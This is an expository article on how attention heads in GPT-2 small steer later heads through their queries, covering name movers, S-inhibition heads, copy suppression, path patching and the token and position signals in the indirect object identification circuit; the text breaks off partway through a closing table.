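# How attention heads steer later heads through their queries: name movers, inhibition heads and copy suppression

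## How one attention head can change what another attends to

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes an attention weight for that position and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The heads are arranged in layers, so later heads work on input that earlier heads have changed. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's attention weights, which changes what the later head copies.

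Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have traced several cases in which one attention head changes what another attends to. Much of this work concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In the best-known case, a handful of its heads make later heads attend less to a name that is repeated in the sentence. Understanding these cases takes some linear algebra and a few kinds of experiment.

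### The residual stream and the attention score

At every token position the model maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The vector begins as the sum of the token's embedding and its position's embedding. Each layer then adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of everything that earlier components have written to it, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this fact. "Writing" here means adding a vector, and "reading" means multiplying the stream by a weight matrix. A head in GPT-2 small reads and writes through only 64 dimensions, so two heads can share the stream with little effect on each other. They interact when the directions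 in which one writes overlap with the directions that the other reads.

Each head has four weight matrices, which work in two pairs. The output and value matrices together form the OV matrix, which sets what the head writes when it attends to a position. The query and key matrices form the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, which sets where the head attends. It does so through a score for each pair of positions:

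score(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the destination, the position where the head writes its output, and x_s is the stream at a source position, from which the head may copy. The query is computed from x_d and the key from x_s. (The formula omits a constant scaling factor.) The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of x_d and x_s when the other stays fixed. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all source positions, so that the weights add up to 100%.

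If a head can attend to only two positions, the names "Mary" and "John", and their scores are equal, each name gets 50% of the attention. If an earlier head then writes a vector that lowers the score of "John" by 2, John's share falls to 0.135 / 1.135, or 12%, since e⁻² is about 0.135, and Mary's rises to 88%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 10 and 8 give the same split as 0 and −2, and a vector that lowered both scores by 2 would leave the split at 50/50.

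Heads often put much of their attention on a default token, such as the first one in the text. If that token scores 2 points above both names, it gets 79% of the attention and each name gets 11%. Lowering John's score by 2 then cuts John to under 2%, but Mary gains only about one percentage point, because most of the freed attention goes to the default token. Mary now gets about 7.4 times as much attention as John, the same ratio as without the default token. So it is often more useful to compare a head's attention to the two names than to look at its attention to one of them.

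### Splitting the score by component

Because x_d is a sum, the score splits too. If o_c(d) stands for what component c wrote at the destination, then

score(d, s) = Σ_c o_c(d)ᵀ W_QK x_s

where c runs over the two embeddings and every head and MLP in the earlier layers. Each term is one component's query-side contribution, the amount by which its output, on entering the query, raises or lowers the score of source s. An invented example shows how the terms combine:

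| Part of the query | Score added at "Mary" | Score added at "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, earlier layer | 3 | 3 |
| Head B, earlier layer | 0 | −2 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |
| Attention, with only these two positions | 88% | 12% |

Head A has the largest terms, but the preference for Mary comes entirely from head B. Head A might still matter a good deal for drawing attention to names in general, away from verbs and commas. A query-side signal can affect the choice between two positions only if it interacts with something that differs between their keys, such as the name's identity or position.

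McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, used this arithmetic to explain why one head in GPT-2 small attends to one name over another. They subtracted one score from the other, which leaves the query multiplied by the difference between the keys, and then split the result by component. The key can be split in the same way, so that each term pairs one part of the query with one part of the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of whole components. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also uses the split to show how much of a score remains unexplained.

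Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before a head reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned rescaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues showed that everything except the division is a fixed operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division scales all the terms at a position by the same number, so the components' shares of a single query can still be compared. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component also changes the other terms. If the removal shrinks the spread by 10%, every other term grows by about 11%. Each source position also has its own divisor, and comparisons between heads in different layers are less reliable because they involve different normalisations.

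The decomposition has other limits. Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the matrix between them depends on the distance between the two positions. Kamath and colleagues also point out that explaining a score does not by itself explain attention, since positions compete in the softmax and a head may attend to one position because the others scored low. And because the decomposition covers only the last step into the query, a large term for head B does not show where head B got its information.

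### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways one head's output can feed another head. In query composition, it enters the later head's query and changes where that head attends from a given position. In key composition, it enters the key at a source position and changes which queries match that position. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, are the standard example of key composition. An earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, which lets the induction head attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Value composition changes what the later head moves without changing its attention pattern. Two heads composed this way act much like one combined head whose attention pattern is the product of theirs. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together carry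 information from two tokens back.

The weights first indicate which heads could compose. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the later head's input matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed this score for every pair of heads in seven models. In GPT-2 small, 61% of the pairs score significantly above chance for query composition, 55% for key composition and 25% for value composition, where chance means a random orientation of the two heads' subspaces. Those shares are too large to single out real circuits. Wang's stricter test kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections, but experiments are still needed to show whether a model uses any of them on a given sentence.

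### The indirect object identification task

Most of the experiments on GPT-2 small use one task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The four positions that matter are IO, the indirect object ("Mary"); S1 and S2, the first and second mentions of the subject ("John"); and END, the last token ("to"), where the model makes its prediction. The model can solve the task by outputting the name that appears only once.

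The prompts come from 15 templates, filled with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all of them single tokens. Each template exists in two orders. In ABBA prompts the indirect object comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and in BABA prompts the subject comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). If every prompt were ABBA, a head that always attended to the first name would appear to identify the indirect object.

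The task also suits the study of queries. In GPT-2, the residual stream at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Mary and John" in the first clause comes before the second "John", so the keys at IO and S1 are the same whichever name is repeated later. If a head at END attends more to IO than to S1 because John was repeated, that information must have reached it through the query.

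The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. A logit is the model's output score for a token, and the model computes one for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49% because it also gave weight to other words.

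Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally and because, apart from normalisation, the contributions of components simply add up. But the difference can grow either because the correct name's logit rises or because the wrong name's falls, so crudely damaging a model that favours the wrong name can look like an improvement. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

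### Two kinds of suppression

Papers on these circuits use "suppression" and "inhibition" for two different operations. In the query-side operation, a head writes a vector that lowers a later head's attention score for some position. In the output-side operation, a head writes a vector that, once multiplied by the unembedding matrix, lowers the logit of some token. Both can make the model less likely to output "John", but holding the later head's attention pattern fixed would remove the query-side effect through that head and leave a direct output-side effect in place.

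The head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small suppresses predictions through its output. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head still depends on a query-side signal to direct its attention to the first "love".

A model can solve IOI without one head steering another. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names and 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. Heads in the same layer cannot receive each other's output, so there was no composition. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other roughly the correct name minus the wrong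 one, so the wrong name largely cancelled at the output. A model with two layers and one head in each did use composition, mainly through queries and keys. These models were trained only on this task, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-2 solves it. But they show that a correct answer is not enough to identify a model's mechanism, which has to be established by intervening in the model.

### Ablation and patching

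The simplest intervention is to remove a component and see how the model's behavior changes. Setting the component's output to zero works poorly because later components may depend on the output's usual average, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. What this removes depends on the reference prompts. An average over IOI prompts would still contain whatever all IOI prompts share, including the fact that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore used reference prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each template to preserve information about grammatical roles.

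Mean ablation can show that a model depends on how a component's output varies across inputs, but not which later component uses that output or whether it enters a query, a key or a value. It can also miss important components, since others may compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

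Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, then runs the rest of the model as usual. The second prompt can differ from the first in a single respect. Changing "When Mary and John" to "When John and Mary", with John still the giver, swaps the positions of the names without changing the answer. To change the identity of a name but not its position, John can be replaced with another name throughout. A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so a null result from one pair doesn't rule out that a component carries other kinds of information.

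The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the model needs the original activation, while copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted run tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, as with a head and its backup, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions, and suspected that some corruptions push a model into states it would not normally enter.

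An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If patching head B changes the answer, B may have acted on the output directly, on a later head's query, or on several things at once. Path patching separates these routes. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, it takes four runs of the model, or forward passes. To measure how head B affects the query of a later head N, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

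1. Run the model on an altered prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store those too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with B's output taken from the altered prompt and every other head held at its original output. Record the query that N would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, with everything normal except that N receives the recorded query. Measure the change in the logit difference.

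The third run stops the change in B from reaching N through other heads. In the fourth, N's keys and values are unchanged, so any change in the answer must come through N's query. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the same procedure to a larger model, GPT-2 medium, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Researchers can also patch many paths at once to test a claim about a whole circuit. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis that the paths through two induction heads in a two-layer model were unimportant. Patching those paths changed the loss, the model's prediction error, by an average of 0.702 per token, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

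An effect that Wang and colleagues count as direct may pass through an MLP, because they let the MLPs between the two heads recompute in the third run. They measure the result at the output, so backup heads can still hide part of the effect. The method also averages over a particular set of prompts, and the same head may do something else on other text. Most importantly for the cases that follow, path patching can show that a vector from one head changes another head's query, but not what the vector encodes. Replacing all the names at once changes both which name was repeated and how the repeated mentions relate to each other. Separating the two requires prompts that change one and hold the other fixed.

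## Inhibition heads that turn name movers away from the repeated name

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit from output to input. They looked first for the heads that write directly to the output, then for the heads that feed those, and so on. They label each head by its layer and number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### The heads that copy the name

Path patching the direct route from each head's output at END to the logits, using the prompts with three unrelated names, had a large effect for only a few of the 144 heads, all in the final layers. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output toward the correct name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, because these negative heads lower the scores of the names they attend to.

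Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention from END on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, called them name movers, and tested the idea in two ways. In one test, they compared a head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

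The second test, the copy score, uses the head's weights. It takes the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplies it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name. It then applies the final layer norm and the unembedding matrix and checks whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. Over 1,000 samples, each of the three name movers passed more than 95% of the time, while an average head passed less than 20%. However, the test uses the stream after the first layer, while the heads normally read it in layers 9 and 10, after many other components have added to it.

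### Why the search turned to queries

If a name mover copies whatever it attends to, the answer depends on where it attends. Wang and colleagues therefore focused on the name movers' attention rather than their values. They studied the query at END and not the keys, arguing that the indirect object comes early in the sentence and that its key probably contains little task-specific information. They didn't path-patch the name movers' keys to check this.

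The argument about early tokens holds for the choice between IO and S1, since neither key can reflect the later repetition. But it does not cover S2, which a name mover can also attend to. By layer 9 the residual stream at S2 contains plenty of evidence that the name is a repeat, and that evidence could lower the name mover's score for S2 through the key.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for an interpretability software library, offers a partial check. It uses eight prompts in pairs that differ only at S2, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary" as the giver. Copying the late heads' attention patterns from one prompt of a pair into the other changed the answer greatly, while copying their values hardly changed it. The result for values partly follows from the prompt design, since the values at both first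 mentions are identical across the pair. The keys there are identical too, so any change in the relative attention to IO and S1 must again come from the query.

The keys still have to contain something for the query to match. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) traced what earlier heads contribute at the IO position as well as at END. They found that the model adds the relevant features at IO very early. For head 9.9, the strength of the key-side signal cleanly separated names from other tokens. This is consistent with the keys marking which tokens are names and the query determining which name gets the attention.

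Variengien, a co-author of the original paper, later reported a more demanding test, causal scrubbing, in a comment on *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the team's companion post. Causal scrubbing replaces everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from another input, here the same template with random names. With the published circuit and all MLPs left in place, the model kept 50% of its logit difference. In a stricter version, the name movers' keys and values at IO and S1 could depend only on the first MLP there, and heads inside the circuit could affect each other only directly. The model then kept 22%. Both figures varied enormously between prompts, and the stricter version changed two things at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the keys. Later layers may still add something useful to the keys or values.

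### The four heads that feed the name movers' queries

Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to identify four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They then replaced the outputs of all four at once with what these heads write when no name is repeated, and the name movers' attention moved from IO towards S1. The heads' normal output must therefore steer the name movers away from S1, so the team named them S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject (S).

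The inhibition heads act at END, where they put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. They pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared.

No single inhibition head produces the full effect. Wang and colleagues also ran the circuit alone, mean-ablating everything outside it, and got a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing all four inhibition heads cut it to 0.24. Keeping only one of the four gave 1.01 for 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3. These four gains over 0.24 add up to 2.26, less than the 2.86 that the heads restore together.

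That may be why some automated searches miss them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) examined a fast method that scores each connection by its estimated importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When it had to produce a small circuit, it lost some of the inhibition heads, whose individual scores were low. Keeping a larger set of connections first and then pruning it preserved all four. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used a slower search that goes through the connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the model's output. The search kept nine heads, including inhibition heads and name movers, and all nine were in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Franco and Crovella built their trace without patching or comparison prompts, and recovered 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6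 as inputs to the name movers, but not 8.10.

The TransformerLens notebook also shows that the information moves from S2 to END in the two layers that contain the inhibition heads. Up to layer 7, copying the residual stream at S2 from one prompt of a pair into the other was enough to transfer the answer. After layer 8, the stream at END had to be copied instead. For the inhibition heads, copying the values mattered and copying the attention patterns did not, the reverse of the result for name movers. An inhibition head attends to S2 whichever name is there, and its output depends on the information at that position.

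### How the repetition gets recorded at S2

The inhibition heads' output depends on where S1 is, yet they don't attend to S1 directly. Some earlier head must have written that information at S2. Wang and colleagues path-patched the inhibition heads' queries, keys and values in turn and found that the values mattered most. Four earlier heads had a significant effect through the values, and they form two pairs.

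The duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1, the earlier copy of the same token. To test whether they do this outside IOI, Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy.

The other pair, 5.5 and 6.9, attends from S2 to the token after S1, which is "went" in the example with Mary and John. Induction heads behave this way, and on the repeated random sequence both were among the five heads with the strongest attention of this kind. They were also among the 20 heads that most raised the score of the correct next token. Path patching into their keys at "went" identified 2.2 and 4.11 as the previous-token heads that mark it as the token after "John". On random tokens, these two attended to the preceding token more than any other head in the model.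 Patching the induction heads' queries found no significant effects.

Induction heads are an odd thing to find here, since predicting "went" after the second "John" doesn't help name the recipient. The notebook's author guesses that the model already had these heads for other purposes. They attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token only when such a copy exists, so their output is also evidence of repetition. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the inhibition heads extract that evidence.

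Neither route into S2 can fully replace the other, at least when the circuit runs alone. Removing the duplicate-token group cuts the logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.60, removing the induction group cuts it to 0.97, and removing both previous-token heads cuts it to 1.31. The duplicate-token and induction groups each include some weaker members, described below.

To test what the duplicate-token and induction heads supply, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts where the repeated name was in the other position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different name in the same position lowered it by less than 8% as much as patching the inhibition heads. These heads therefore supply the name's position, which *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*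 (2024) narrows to whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The name's identity must reach the inhibition heads some other way. The simplest candidate is the residual stream at S2, which represents "John" without input from these heads.

Most of this evidence concerns where heads attend and what happens when their outputs change. Wang and colleagues listed checks on the weights they had no time to make, such as whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices give high scores to matching tokens and whether their OV matrices copy positional information. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) supplied some of the missing detail by splitting weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Two pieces score highly as a connection if they are active on the same text and the direction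 the first writes lines up with the one the second reads. Without any training on the known circuit, their method found a piece of head 3.0 that handles duplicate names and a piece of head 5.5 that handles induction, both feeding the inhibition mechanism in head 8.6.

### Influences through the inhibition heads' keys

The inhibition heads' keys at S2 affect how strongly these heads attend to S2. Path patching into those keys showed that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also help.

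Wang and colleagues called heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. Apart from the first token in the text, head 5.8 attends most to the token after S1, but that attention is still below 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to the token after S1 and to tokens before S1. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also to tokens in between, and it didn't stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens. In ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it also attends to an earlier copy. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that all three heads amplify the position signal written by the main duplicate-token and induction heads. They would have that effect if they made the inhibition heads attend more to S2, because the inhibition heads would then copy more of what is stored there.

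The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model choose the correct name through the inhibition heads' values, but slightly hinder it through the keys. A single total for each head would have hidden these opposite effects.

### One prompt through the whole chain

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are as follows.

| Position of the head's output | Heads | Where they attend | What they write |
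|---|---|---|---|
| "went" (the token after S1) | Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | First "John" | The token before this one was "John" |
| Second "John" (S2) | Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | First "John" | This name has occurred before, and where |
| Second "John" (S2) | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | "went" | Further evidence of the repetition and its position |
| Final "to" (END) | Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Second "John" | Which name is repeated and where it first stood |
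| Final "to" (END) | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | "Mary", as the next token |

The chain uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads' output enters the induction heads' keys at "went". The output of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John" enters the inhibition heads' values, which carry it to the final "to". It enters a query only at "to", where it makes the name movers score the first "John" lower than they otherwise would and attend more to "Mary". The duplicate-token and induction heads don't feed each other. Each pair adds its output to the residual stream at the second "John", where the inhibition heads read the sum.

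The order of the layers makes this possible. The induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, after the two previous-token heads and before the inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. A name mover in layer 9 can therefore use the outputs of all these heads.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads, including the negative, backup and fuzzy heads, though the abstract in the ICLR conference record says 28. It remains a standard point of comparison. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the 26 heads, at these same positions, as its hand-made reference for the task. But the circuit describes an average over many prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that the components and signals GPT-2 small uses on a single prompt depend heavily on the order of the names.

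### What the authors left unexplained

Wang and colleagues did not explain why the inhibition heads attend to S2. When they patched the inhibition heads' queries, they found no earlier head with a significant direct effect, but the comparison prompts may be partly responsible. In the prompts with three unrelated names, the name at S2 is still the subject of the last clause. If an earlier component directs the inhibition heads to that subject, its output could be much the same on both sets of prompts, and patching would show little effect. The companion post offers another explanation, that many components each contribute a small part. Franco and Crovella's trace found one possible contributor, head 2.8, which attends to the verb of giving and feeds head 8.6.

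The circuit also leaves out something that the later MLPs do together and the task needs. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, but the notebook's author suspects that this has little to do with IOI. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and later layers use its output to identify the token. Removing any one of the other eleven MLPs has little effect, but removing all eleven lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model favors the wrong name.

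Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the layer norms either, though these could strengthen or weaken an inhibition head's output before it reaches a name mover.

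## What the inhibition message says: which name, and where it stood

The inhibition heads' output could reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John" by lowering the score of any key that belongs to the name "John". It could also lower the score of the name in a particular position, such as the second name in the sentence, whichever name that is. Wang and colleagues found evidence of both and called these parts of the message the token signal and the position signal. On an ordinary prompt both parts favor the same answer, so measuring them separately requires messages in which one part is right and the other is wrong.

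### Mixing the two signals

Wang and colleagues ran the model on an original prompt, replaced the outputs of all four inhibition heads with their outputs from a second prompt, and let the rest of the model recompute. They used activation patching rather than path patching because the name movers, backup heads and negative heads in later layers influence one another, and path patching would have frozen those interactions.

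Three changes to the original prompt produced the second prompts:

- **Random names.** Another name replaces each name, the same one at every mention. The inhibition heads then write the correct position and an unrelated name.
- **Swapped positions.** "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary", with John still the giver. The name is correct and the position is wrong.
- **Exchanged roles.** The order stays "Mary and John", but Mary becomes the giver. She is now the repeated name, so the name and the position are both wrong.

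Combining these changes gives every mix of a correct or inverted position with a correct, random or inverted name. For instance, swapping the names' positions and also exchanging their roles gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now Mary instead of John, but its first mention is still the second name in the sentence, as John's was originally.

In the table below, "Anna" and "Paul" stand for random names. The model's input is always the original sentence about Mary and John, so the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's.

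| Names in the second prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Prediction | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 | +0.25 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 | +0.14 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 | +0.45 |
| John and Mary … John | Inverted | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 | +0.33 |
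| Paul and Anna … Paul | Inverted | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 | +0.35 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | +0.14 |

Inverting both signals makes the model favor "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary". The name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it, although everything the model computed before the inhibition heads came from the original sentence.

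When the signals conflict, position outweighs name. The odds are still about 6 to 1 in favor of "Mary" when the position is correct and the name is wrong, but about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "John" when only the name is correct.

The token signal could lower the name movers' attention to "John" or raise their attention to "Mary". These numbers can't distinguish the two, since exchanging the roles changes both names. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) split the inhibition heads' outputs into labelled parts and measured what each part adds to the query of name mover 10.0. The parts for the position and for the subject's name contributed significantly, while the part for the indirect object's name did not. This supports the view that the signal lowers attention to "John", at least for that head.

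### How nearly the effects add up

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results with a formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name. Inverting the position therefore lowers the prediction by 4.62, and inverting the name lowers it by 1.98.

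The formula's predictions are too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average. That is about 8% of the baseline when computed from the rounded figures above, close to the 7% that Wang and colleagues report. Most of the error is a missing constant, since adding 0.28 brings every prediction to within about 0.17 of the observed value. The constant would represent a preference for "Mary" that does not depend on the inhibition heads' message. It is similar in size to the 0.24 that remained when Wang and colleagues removed these heads from the isolated circuit, but the two experiments differ enough that this may be a coincidence.

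The remaining errors are small departures from additivity. Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the name is correct and by 4.93 when it is inverted. A random name should give a logit difference halfway between those for the correct and inverted names, but it does so only roughly. With the original position, changing the correct name to a random one lowers the logit difference by 1.10, and changing the random name to the inverted one lowers it by another 0.68.

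Wang and colleagues tested a token signal with no useful information but never an uninformative position signal, so each message pointed to either the right position or the wrong one. The formula implies that the name alone would give a logit difference of about 1, but none of the experiments measured this.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, using new prompts and leaving out the random names. Their best fit was 0.048 + 2.005 S_pos + 0.768 S_tok. Position again had the larger effect, 2.6 times that of the token, compared with 2.3 times in the original experiment. The constant fell from 0.28 to nearly zero, which suggests that its original value was partly due to the prompts used.

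Their description differs from the original in one detail. They write that exchanging the roles inverts the name and preserves the position, but it inverts both, as the example with Mary as the giver shows. The error is probably only in the wording, because labelling the original data that way would give a position coefficient of about −0.1, far from 2.005.

The additive formula describes averages well, but it was much less accurate when Mueller and colleagues tested it on individual prompts. They tried to change one signal at a time by patching only some of the heads, or only part of the heads' output, and compared the model's logit difference with the formula's prediction. With their best method, the mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. This means a typical error of almost 1.5, about as large as the whole effect of reversing the name. Some of this error must reflect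 ordinary variation, since the logit difference differs between prompts even without patching.

The same tests suggest that different heads convey the position and the name, though the split is loose. Patching 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together came closest to changing the position alone, with an error of 2.45, while no single head had an error below 5.81. For the name, Mueller and colleagues chose head 8.10, with an error of 2.82, but head 7.9 did just as well at 2.80. The name result is also weaker evidence. Reversing the name should change the answer by only about 1.5, so even a head with little effect would have a small error.

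*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later used this experiment, which compares token and position signals, as one of its criteria for classifying a head as an inhibition head.

### What "position" could mean

The inhibition heads get the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Those heads attend from S2 to S1 or to the token after it, and could pick up several kinds of information there. Variengien described the signal as information about S1's position that is "not as straightforward as a projection of its positional embedding".

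The signal could be the name's absolute position, such as "fourth token in the text". To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer prefix, which moved all the names further along but kept the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The average logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after, so the signal does not depend on absolute position. They expected most of the signal to be the relative distance between S1 and S2.

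The prefix test is compatible with that, but it also preserved the order of the names and everything around them. The six-prompt experiment can't settle this either, because swapping two names changes several things at once. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the second "John" comes six tokens after the first. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", it comes eight tokens after. The swap also makes "John" the first name instead of the second and puts it before "and" instead of after.

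The order of the names also changes what the induction heads read, since the token after S1 is "went" in the ABBA prompt but "and" in the BABA prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the two orders as separate datasets because the important parts of the prompt appear in a different sequence in each.

Distance and name order are different kinds of information, even though a swap changes both. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", the repeated name appears eight tokens earlier as the first name. In another template, "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards Mary", the distance is also eight tokens, but the repeated name is the second. A name mover that received only the distance would have to combine it with the current position to find the right key. A message that encoded "second name" would work in both sentences if the keys mark which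 name is second.

Later work often assumes the simpler reading, that the signal encodes name order. Mueller and colleagues describe the position as "first or second". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) treats it as a yes-or-no variable for whether the subject is the first name, and looks for it along a single direction. But in a phrase such as "Mary and John", the first name always comes before "and" and the second after it, so experiments that only swap the names can't distinguish a signal about name order from one about position relative to "and".

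### The role of "and"

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found the connection with "and" by using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers applied one to the attention output of layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, and removed the features at S2 one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed.

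All three features respond to repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". Two matter mainly on BABA prompts and seem to mark a repeated token whose earlier copy came before "and". The third matters on ABBA prompts and marks a repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and". Path patching from the features into the inhibition heads' values identified the same three, so they are on the route that carries the position signal. Layers 3 and 6, which contain duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 6.9, have similar features.

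People describe features by reading examples and interpreting them, so the researchers also tested the idea without the autoencoder. They built altered prompts with random names, filler text at the start, and more filler between S1 and S2. This changed the names, their absolute positions and the distance between the mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". They then patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 from these prompts into the originals. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where the result of setting those outputs to zero is 0%.

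In a second test they replaced only the word "and". The model kept 68% for "plus", 47% for "with", 44% for "alongside", 35% for a comma, 33% for "besides" and 29% for "including". The replacements should have had little effect if the signal were simply "first name" or "second name".

The tests compare with the possible meanings of "position" as follows.

| What the signal might encode | Longer prefix | New names and filler text | Another word for "and" |
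|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position of S1 | Changed | Changed | Same |
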